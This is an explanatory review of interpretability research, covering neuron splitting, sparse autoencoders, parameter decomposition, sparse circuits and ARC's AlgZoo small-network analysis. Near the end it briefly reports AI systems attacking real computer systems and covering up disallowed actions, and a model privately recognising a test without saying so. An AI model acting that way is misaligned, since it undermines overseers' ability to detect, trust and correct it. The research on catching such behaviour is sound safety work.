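Looking at how each trigger activates a unit helps establish that the triggers are separate. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that sorting texts by meaning isn't enough, because it ignores how each text activates the unit. They study transcoder features instead of neurons. For each text, they list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation, then group texts whose lists overlap. If one text's contributors are A, B and C, and another's are B, C and D, the texts share two of the four contributors, so their similarity is 0.5.

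Different causes are good evidence that a neuron has separate triggers, but they don't prove it. A dog detector probably recognises heads facing left and right through partly different earlier neurons, yet "dog head" describes both well.

Recognising a fragment requires looking at the other neurons in its layer. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) sorts the images that most activate a neuron into clusters and finds a direction in the layer's activations for each cluster. The activations for a cluster's images were much more similar to that cluster's direction than to the neuron's own. Part of this difference is expected, because a direction chosen to fit some images will usually fit them better than one chosen without them.

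An intervention is a stronger test. Barez and colleagues expect that raising or lowering a real feature will change behaviour associated with its concept. If changing a direction affects only predictions about HTTP requests, while changing the neuron also affects predictions about Korean text, the direction is the better unit for explaining HTTP requests.

More than one of these possibilities can be true of the same neuron. Neuron 1 in the table responds separately to Korean text and to citations. It alone represents Korean text, but citations are represented across both neurons, so neuron 1 holds only part of the representation of citations.

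### Splitting a neuron into clusters

One way to complete the account is to keep the neuron and write a separate explanation for each trigger. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, automate this for language models in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the texts that most activate a neuron and writes a broad description that keeps every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits the description into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when the '#' symbol appears in a comment".
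3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and the condition nearest the centre of each cluster represents it.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative up to five times, with eight candidates per round. A simulator scores the candidates, as in Transluce's method, and the system keeps the best one.

They tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The ranges below cover the averages for the four layers.

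| Model | Clusters per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, which isn't surprising because the rewriting step selects for this score. Liu and colleagues compare the scores only with those of their own system without rewriting, so this doesn't show that several explanations predict a neuron better than one good explanation. Even the highest average score, 0.66, corresponds to less than half of the variance in the activations. They also chose the neurons in each layer that activate most often, which may have more triggers than a typical neuron.

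It's also unclear whether the clusters are separate triggers. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, Transluce's method gives a single label: names of American cities, often ones with a university, such as Corvallis and Fort Collins. NeuronScope gives three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any town or city in the world. These are nested, since Rolla is one of the university towns covered by the single label, and university towns are towns. If the broadest explanation is right, the other two add little. The clusters are based on the wording of GPT-4o's descriptions, which can differ greatly even when the trigger is the same.

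In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) instead split neurons in image models by what causes them to activate. They take a neuron's strongest activations and calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each one. They then cluster these contributions and replace the neuron with one subunit per cluster. If one cluster clearly depends on an earlier unit more than the other clusters do, its subunit gets the whole weight from that unit. If no cluster or group of clusters clearly depends on it more than the rest, all the subunits share the weight equally.

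Suppose a neuron like 4e:55 has a weight of 2 from a "fur" unit, 3 from a "metal" unit and 1 from an "edge" unit. The cat subunit gets the fur weight, the car subunit gets the metal weight, and each gets half of the edge weight. If a picture of a car produces activations of 0 for fur, 2 for metal and 2 for edge, the original neuron's total is 0 + 6 + 2 = 8. The cat subunit contributes 1 and the car subunit 7, for the same total.

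The subunits always add up to the original total, so the network behaves exactly as before. This is an advantage over methods that only approximate the neuron, but it doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful, because any division of the weights would add up too. The method also finds clusters only among strong activations, so it can miss a trigger that activates the neuron more weakly.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

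If a feature is spread over many neurons, splitting one of them can't recover it. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on all 512 neurons of Anthropic's small model at once. With $\mathbf{x}$ as the list of the neurons' activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length 1 that represents feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which keeps most of them at zero.

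The penalty allows the method to undo superposition. In the two-neuron example, a citation produces the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could describe this as Korean plus HTTP, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Or it could use a citation feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The second description has the lower penalty, and it is correct unless the text contains both Korean and an HTTP request.

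The equation also gives a candidate for the complete account of a single neuron. The activation of neuron $j$ is approximately

$$b_j + \sum_i f_i\,d_{i,j}$$

so its triggers are the features whose directions have a sizeable positive entry for that neuron.

The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activations, and focused on one with 4,096. Its features respond to things like DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text, nutrition statements and HTTP requests. A human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much more interpretable. Automated labels also predicted activations better for features than for neurons. Raising a feature's activation changed the model's text in predictable ways.

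In the small human comparison, a single author rated 162 features and neurons, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) note in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They ran a much larger test, with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting ones, then picked which of two further images belonged with the first nine. People found learned directions consistently easier to recognise than neurons, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

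The choice of unit also changed which model seemed easier to interpret. People found ResNet50 easier to interpret than VGG16 when they judged learned directions, but not when they judged neurons, because ResNet50 had more superposition. A study of neurons alone may therefore underrate a model just because it spreads its features across more neurons.

Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative entries. They chose it over sparse autoencoders partly because autoencoders can learn directions with negative entries, which activations can't have after a ReLU. They also found autoencoders too sensitive to training settings. Participants in their study saw only the images that activated a unit most, which may cover little of its behaviour.

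### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Results like these support the more radical view, held by Bricken and colleagues, that researchers may have failed to explain some neurons only because those neurons aren't natural parts of the network. Barez and colleagues describe a wider shift in the field from neurons to features.

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) make the case with principal components, a simpler set of directions. These are perpendicular directions in a layer's activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the first 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, whereas it takes the 2,782 neurons that vary most to account for the same share.

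This gap is weaker evidence against neurons than it looks. The first 42 principal components are, by definition, the 42 perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, so no selection of 42 neurons could have beaten them. The gap does show that the neurons' activations overlap heavily, so explaining them one by one would repeat a lot of work. Dey and colleagues also tested how removing directions from each layer affected accuracy. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons, though removing a direction with more variance also removes more of the signal.

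In one study, 22 people saw images arranged along a principal component or a neuron and had to tell the correct order from a shuffled one. They did better with components on average. But a smooth change across the images doesn't mean that a component represents one concept. Bağcı and colleagues classify principal components as stable and exact but not effective at separating concepts. There also can't be more components than neurons, so components can't give every feature its own direction when features outnumber neurons.

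The usual reply is that the units proposed to replace neurons also leave something out. The network itself computes a neuron's activation, whereas an autoencoder only approximates it, and the approximation can hurt the model's performance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model performed only as well as GPT-4 would have with 10% of its training compute.

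Learned features also depend on the size of the autoencoder researchers choose. A larger one may split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the list of triggers for a given neuron can grow even though the neuron hasn't changed. Bağcı and colleagues add that ordinary autoencoders give different features on repeated runs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that some features still respond to several unrelated things, and others respond to patterns so specific that their labels are vague. Bricken and colleagues said they had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and they took no position on whether models are really made of features.

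The evidence favours learned directions over neurons for naming what a layer represents. Neurons may still help explain how a model produces a particular answer, since circuits of neurons in Llama can be about as small as circuits of learned features.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Bushnaq and colleagues think that both neurons and autoencoder features are the wrong parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, breaks up the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

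$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent detects one direction, $V_c$, and writes in one direction, $U_c$. This resembles a singular value decomposition, but there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions needn't be perpendicular.

The input weights of neuron $j$ are approximately $\sum_c U_{c,j} V_c$, where subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $V_c$ and writes to neuron $j$ with strength $U_{c,j}$. Suppose one subcomponent detects emoticons and another detects brackets, and they write to two neurons with strengths (1, 0.5) and (0, 2). Neuron 1 then responds only to emoticons. Neuron 2 has the input weights $0.5\,V_{\text{emoticon}} + 2\,V_{\text{bracket}}$ and looks polysemantic, although each subcomponent detects only one thing.

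The method finds the subcomponents using a second network that predicts which of them the model needs at each token. Training keeps the number of needed subcomponents low. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the others is partly or wholly removed, including the most harmful combinations an automated search can find. Without this requirement, the method could create a separate component for every training example, and these components would reproduce the outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works.

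Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. When they allowed more subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders produced more features. In a test where a language model had to pick the odd one out among several inputs, the subcomponents were about as coherent as transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored those with very low predicted importance.

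Some subcomponents had clear causal roles. After an opening angle bracket and its contents, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents reduced this to 0.046, and the model shifted towards other kinds of closing mark. In another experiment, the researchers edited one subcomponent active on emoticons to make the model complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects.

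This method has a residue as well:

| What the researchers kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

These shares are for the whole model, while the 10% for GPT-4 came from replacing a single layer. But GPT-4 is vastly larger, so the comparison is rough. The decomposition is also fragile. A search for harmful removals, limited to subcomponents that the model supposedly didn't need, changed the model's predictions moderately after 20 steps and drastically after 320.

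Polysemanticity also reappeared in some decompositions, where one subcomponent did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed along its direction or against it. Bushnaq and colleagues penalized frequent use to encourage such subcomponents to split. They acknowledge that they haven't fully explained how subcomponents combine at the neurons' nonlinear functions. A complete account of the model would therefore still have to include the neurons.

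### Networks with few connections

A researcher who can choose how to train a model may be able to keep some neurons from responding to several unrelated things. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained language models similar to GPT-2 but forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few dozen others instead of thousands. Anthropic had instead tried limiting how many neurons are active at once.

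One of these models learned to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this uses one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head in a later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still works without the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task if researchers delete the circuit's few connections.

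*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, on a set of simple tasks, weight-sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, but that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An explanation of a weight based on one kind of text may therefore fail on another, as can happen with a neuron.

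Removing connections makes it harder, but not impossible, for a neuron to start responding to unrelated things. The on-or-off neuron that activates in contexts A and B needs very few connections, and training would still reward it for being ambiguous.

Making a model of a given size sparser, by setting more of its weights to zero, simplifies its circuits but makes it less capable. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret, but they are inefficient to train and run. To apply the approach to an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. An explanation of the sparse model applies to the original only as far as the bridges are accurate.

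OpenAI says that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. The researchers could only partly explain the circuit for a slightly harder task, working out the type of a variable in a Python function.

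## A 16-neuron network that has not been fully explained

Even networks with a few hundred parameters can be too hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, that learned simple tasks. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of making AI systems safe. The largest network the Center's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next one they studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and they understand only part of it.

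This network takes ten numbers as input and should output the position of the second-largest. It is right 95.3% of the time on numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### The equations

The network is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads its inputs one at a time, uses the same weights at each step and carries its neurons' activations forward as a memory. If $h_t$ is the list of 16 activations after $t$ numbers, then

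$$h_0 = 0 \qquad h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\right) \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh} h_{10}$$

The matrix $W^{hi}$ has 16 weights, one from the incoming number $x_t$ to each neuron. $W^{hh}$ has 256, one from every neuron to every neuron, and $W^{oh}$ has 160, which turn the final activations into ten logits, one for each position. There are no biases. The network receives each number only once, so the 16 activations have to hold all the information about earlier numbers that is used later.

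### A running maximum in two neurons

After the researchers rescaled the neurons, which doesn't change what a ReLU network does, some of the weights came out close to 1, −1 or 0. Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to receive almost nothing from the other 14. When the network reads a number $x$, their new activations are approximately

$$h_2' = \text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4) \qquad\qquad h_4' = \text{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4)$$

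Let $m$ be the old sum $h_2 + h_4$, which can't be negative. Neuron 2 simply takes the value $m$. Neuron 4 takes the amount by which $x$ exceeds $m$, or 0 if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore

$$m + \text{ReLU}(x - m) = \max(m, x)$$

The sum starts at 0, so after each step it equals the largest number so far, or 0 if all of them were negative. Here is what happens with the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and −0.3:

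| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the increase since then. Someone working from an activation dataset would probably have labeled neuron 4 "new record". That label correctly describes what activates the neuron, but it leaves out that neurons 2 and 4 together store the current maximum.

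### Comparing each number with the maximum

Neurons 6 and 7 take their input from this pair and from the new number:

$$h_6' = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - x) \qquad\qquad h_7' = \text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4 - x)$$

Neuron 7 measures how far the new number is below the earlier maximum. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison using only neuron 2. Because neuron 2 is one step behind, this comparison leaves out the number just before the new one.

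Neuron 1 combines all four:

$$h_1' = \text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4 + h_6 - h_7 - x)$$

The difference $h_6 - h_7$ corrects the maximum for one missing number. After $t$ numbers, neuron 1 is approximately

$$\max(0, x_0, \ldots, x_{t-4}, x_{t-2}, x_{t-1}) - x_{t-1}$$

The number missing from this list is $x_{t-3}$, the one read two steps before the latest. If we add a fourth input of 0.4 to the example, the three neurons take these values:

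| Number read | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the last row, neuron 1 calculates 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Adding the 0.4 back gives 0.5, which is the largest of the four numbers if we leave out 1.2.

The Center calls this a leave-one-out maximum. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. A full set of these features would therefore give the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. The network's task is to find the position of the second-largest, which it would still have to compute.

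Three neurons in this network give a small example of reusing an explanation. "The largest number so far, leaving out the one read $k$ steps ago, minus the latest number" describes neuron 6 with $k = 1$ and neuron 1 with $k = 2$. If no number is left out, it also describes neuron 7.

### Where the weight analysis stalls

The researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and finds the second-largest number with 99% accuracy. These features are therefore enough to do the task well, but the trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be using exactly this design. The researchers could not match most of its neurons to neurons in the hand-built network, and the trained network may find the second-largest number differently. The hand-written curve detectors for InceptionV1 were better evidence of how trained neurons work, because they responded to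 drawn curves much as the trained neurons did.

The five neurons described so far were the easiest to explain, because each has strong connections to only a few others. Most of the remaining 11 receive input from many neurons at once, so there is no short formula to read off from their connections.

The third problem is that the weights are only close to 1, −1 and 0, and the errors build up as later neurons depend on earlier ones. Neuron 1's final value of 0.1 was a small difference between larger numbers. If the values 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 were each wrong by 0.03, the result could be wrong by 0.09, which is nearly as large as 0.1. The researchers did not account for these errors.

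### Predicting accuracy from the weights

The Center requires more than a partial understanding of the network. Its researchers want an argument that starts from the weights and ends with a number for how often the network is right, which they call a mechanistic estimate. For example, "There are ten positions, so the accuracy is 10%" is a mechanistic estimate, but a very inaccurate one for this network.

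Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that the Center has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 inputs, a researcher following the rule can't assume they are correlated in general and has to derive the correlation from the weights. The rule would exclude most of the evidence in earlier sections, including every correlation between a label and an activation.

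The Center judges an estimate in two ways. One compares it with random sampling, which means running the network on random sequences and counting the right answers. If the true accuracy is $p$, the average squared error of an estimate from $N$ sequences is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

Estimating an accuracy of 95.3% from 1,000 sequences gives a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. Running the network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, so running it on all 1,000 sequences takes about 2.9 million. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is equally accurate for the same amount of computation. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so the Center averages the squared error over copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. Averaging over networks trained from different seeds would be better but would take more computation.

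Sampling is a cheap and simple method, yet the Center says that matching it on the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough.

The other test, surprise accounting, is harder to pass. It adds up, in bits, the surprise of the facts an explanation relies on. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds 1 bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because $2^{11} = 2048$. The researcher then adds whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. The Center counts a network as fully understood when the total is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. An explanation that needs many more bits lists facts about the weights without showing why they occur together.

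### A 10-parameter network that passes

The smallest network in the same family has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It makes about one mistake in 13,000. The Center's analysis led to a hand-built version that makes none. All its weights are 1 or −1. If its two neurons have activations $p$ and $q$, then reading a number $x$ changes them to

$$p' = \text{ReLU}(x - p + q) \qquad\qquad q' = \text{ReLU}(p - q - x)$$

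At the end, the logit is $p - q$ for the first position and $q - p$ for the second.

After the first number, the neurons hold $\text{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_0)$, whose difference is $x_0$. After the second, they hold $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The logit for the first position is then $x_1 - x_0$ and the logit for the second is $x_0 - x_1$, so the position of the smaller number always has the larger logit.

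The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. The second logit minus the first is always of the form

$$a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. They take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of these, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. For example, if both numbers are positive and $x_1$ is larger, then $a_1 > a_0$ guarantees that the difference is negative and the network correctly picks the first position.

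In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network is wrong only in the slivers between the line $x_0 = x_1$ and the line where its answer changes. These slivers make up about 1 part in $2\pi \times 2048$, or 1 in 13,000, of the plane. This is very close to the measured error rate, so a handful of calculations gave an estimate that would otherwise have taken tens of thousands of samples.

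The explanation also passes the surprise test:

| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Training probably had to use about this many bits of optimisation, since the network would be less accurate if the coefficients did not nearly match. The Center says only that the two numbers plausibly agree, because nobody has measured how many bits training used.

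The same approach worked less clearly for the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. Their estimates roughly matched the results of sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy.

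Checking every region is infeasible for ten numbers and 16 neurons, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The bits of optimisation can't exceed the bits needed to store the weights, which is 13,824 for 432 weights of 32 bits each, so even one yes-or-no check per region would soon exceed what the test allows.

### Two readers' attempts

After the Center published the networks, two readers tried to explain the large one and posted their results in the comments. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and looked at the total that each receives from the previous step's activations, before the new number and the ReLU. For each neuron $n$, this total was close to

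$$a_n(\delta)\,M + b_n(\delta)\,\max(S, 0)$$

where $M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ is the second-largest so far, and $\delta$ is how many steps ago the largest appeared. The formula has an $R^2$ of 0.992, which means that it leaves 0.8% of the variance unexplained. For some subsets of the data, the unexplained share was closer to 5%.

The Center's account of three of these neurons is a special case of the reader's formula. In that account, neuron 7 always receives $M$. Neuron 6 leaves out the latest number, so it receives $M$ unless that number was the largest, in which case it receives $S$. Neuron 1 does the same with the number before that. Each neuron therefore receives either $M$ or $S$. The reader's formula allows any mixture of the two, and it also covers neuron 8, for which the Center gave no formula.

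The reader acknowledged knowing only partly how the weights produce this behaviour, and had not examined ten of the neurons or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position. The formula also came from fitting recorded activations, which the Center's rule doesn't allow. Even a very good fit doesn't predict accuracy, because the network is wrong on only 4.7% of sequences and the unexplained 0.8% of the variance could be concentrated in those.

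The second reader, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network. Almost every ablation hurt its accuracy badly, so the 11 neurons without a formula also contribute to its accuracy. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. The network's mistakes must therefore come from interference by the other eight inputs.

With only two numbers left, the network was easier to study. Keane found that the order of the two affects which neurons fall silent. If the largest number comes first, a different set of neurons falls silent for each possible gap between it and the second-largest. If the second-largest comes first, the largest silences all the neurons that compare numbers when it arrives.

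Keane then used this to turn the network into ordinary matrix multiplication. Once we know which neurons are active at each step, the ReLU only multiplies some activations by 1 and the others by 0. If $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros, the steps after the second number combine into a single matrix:

$$h_{10} = \left(D_9 W^{hh}\right)\cdots\left(D_k W^{hh}\right) h_k = \Phi\, h_k$$

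There is one such matrix for each of the 90 ways to place the two numbers in order. Keane analysed them with eigenvalues and singular values:

| | Largest number first | Second-largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest eigenvalue of $\Phi$ | 0.76–1.05 | 1.37–2.91 |
| Variance in the logits explained by the top singular value | | 87–93% |
| Variance explained by the top three | 94–98% | |

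A state along the leading eigenvector stays roughly the same size when the largest number comes first, and grows when the largest number comes second. In both cases, only two or three directions have much effect on the logits. In Keane's description, the state moves along a spiral, its angle depends on how long ago a number arrived, and the output weights turn that angle into a position. An offset about a quarter of the size separates the two orders.

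This is the only account so far of how the network finds a position, which the Center's formulas and the first reader's fit leave out. It describes directions across all 16 neurons, so it doesn't give any single neuron a meaning. But Keane confirms one of the Center's formulas, since neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum.

Someone replied asking Keane to turn the analysis into a mechanistic estimate by deriving the correlations from the weights. Keane then did the matrix analysis above, but it takes the patterns of active neurons as known and covers only sequences in which eight of the ten numbers are zero. The network makes no mistakes on those sequences, so an estimate built on this analysis would predict 100% accuracy and miss all the errors on ordinary sequences.

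### Other seeds and later methods

The Center also released five networks with the same design, each trained from a different seed. Its researchers expect at least one of them to be fairly similar to the network they analysed, but they have not checked. The running maximum would be easy to look for. After rescaling, one neuron should ignore the new number and add its own value to its partner's, and the partner should subtract that sum from the new number. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so we don't know whether even the explanation of neurons 2 and 4 holds in other networks.

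Research on other recurrent networks gives some reason for doubt. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) compared 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or keeping track of a position, and found that networks that perform a task equally well can have very different internal solutions. On harder tasks, the networks' activations changed over time in more similar ways, but their weights differed more. If this also holds for finding the second-largest number, Keane's spiral is more likely to recur in other networks than the particular weights of neurons 2 and 4. Larger networks were more alike in every respect, so an explanation of a 16-neuron network is less likely to be reusable than an explanation of a larger one.

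No one seems to have produced the estimate that the Center asked for, either. Its researchers have made progress on a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts from the known distribution of the inputs and tracks how each layer's weights transform the statistics of the activations. For wide networks, this takes fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

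These networks have random weights, so they contain no learned algorithm that the method could miss. For trained networks, the paper conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method if it is also given the history of how training selected the weights. Winer describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as "advice". Such advice would have to include structure like the running maximum, but here researchers found that structure by reading the weights.

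### Whether to aim for full explanation

The Center published AlgZoo while researchers were debating whether to try to explain networks completely. A month earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced that ambitious reverse-engineering would no longer be the main aim of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team now picks problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on test tasks, and it called on more researchers in companies and universities to do the same. Nanda had previously led the modular addition study, one of the most successful attempts to understand a network completely.

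The Center instead concluded from the field's slow progress that researchers who want full understanding have spent too much effort partly understanding enormous models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. Its own networks find the second-largest of ten numbers, which large language models can also do easily, so it considers explaining these networks "practically a prerequisite" for explaining large models completely.

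Researchers have struggled to explain small networks before. In 2024, Anthropic's team wrote in its Transformer Circuits Thread that a network for recognising handwritten digits was fairly easy to explain if it had no hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons seemed inscrutable, and the team eventually moved on to language models. It said the field had had more success explaining parts of much more sophisticated networks than the MLP layers of small ones.

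That pattern weakens the Center's argument somewhat. Keane's ablations suggest that a network with 16 neurons has to use nearly all of them for everything it does, while a large model may have enough neurons to reserve some for one task. The small network could then be harder to explain than the part of a large model that does the same task.

Nick Cammarata, who studied the curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks large models are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reports preliminary audits of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on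 the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved network's.

If a shortage of neurons had caused the confusion, those improvements should not have removed it. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. On this view, most neurons that seem to have several unrelated triggers began with one and expanded to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

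Cammarata and the Center can both be right, because they mean different things by understanding. Neuron 7 in the AlgZoo network performs one function, which a short formula can describe, and it would pass Cammarata's audit. Even if every neuron in a network were like this, nobody might be able to predict the network's accuracy from its weights. Winer argues that examining a model one neuron at a time could never rule out deception, because deception would arise from how the neurons interact.

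The Center wants numerical predictions so that it can detect failures too rare to observe. Testers would probably never see a catastrophic failure that happened once in a billion conversations, but an estimate from the model's weights might reveal it. The Center would like an algorithm to produce the argument behind the estimate, and doesn't need people to understand it. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. The AlgZoo results show that this goal is still far off, since the best analysis of 16 neurons can't yet match sampling for failures that happen once in 21 sequences.

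Anthropic's team, which had promoted full explanation more than most, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and researchers need to find out why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour.

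One alternative is to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm such findings with other methods.

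A description like this covers a whole vector, so it doesn't explain any single neuron. It also doesn't show how the weights produced the vector. By the Center's standard, it isn't an explanation. But it gave the people auditing Claude something they could check before release, and the Center has no comparable result for a trained model of any useful size.
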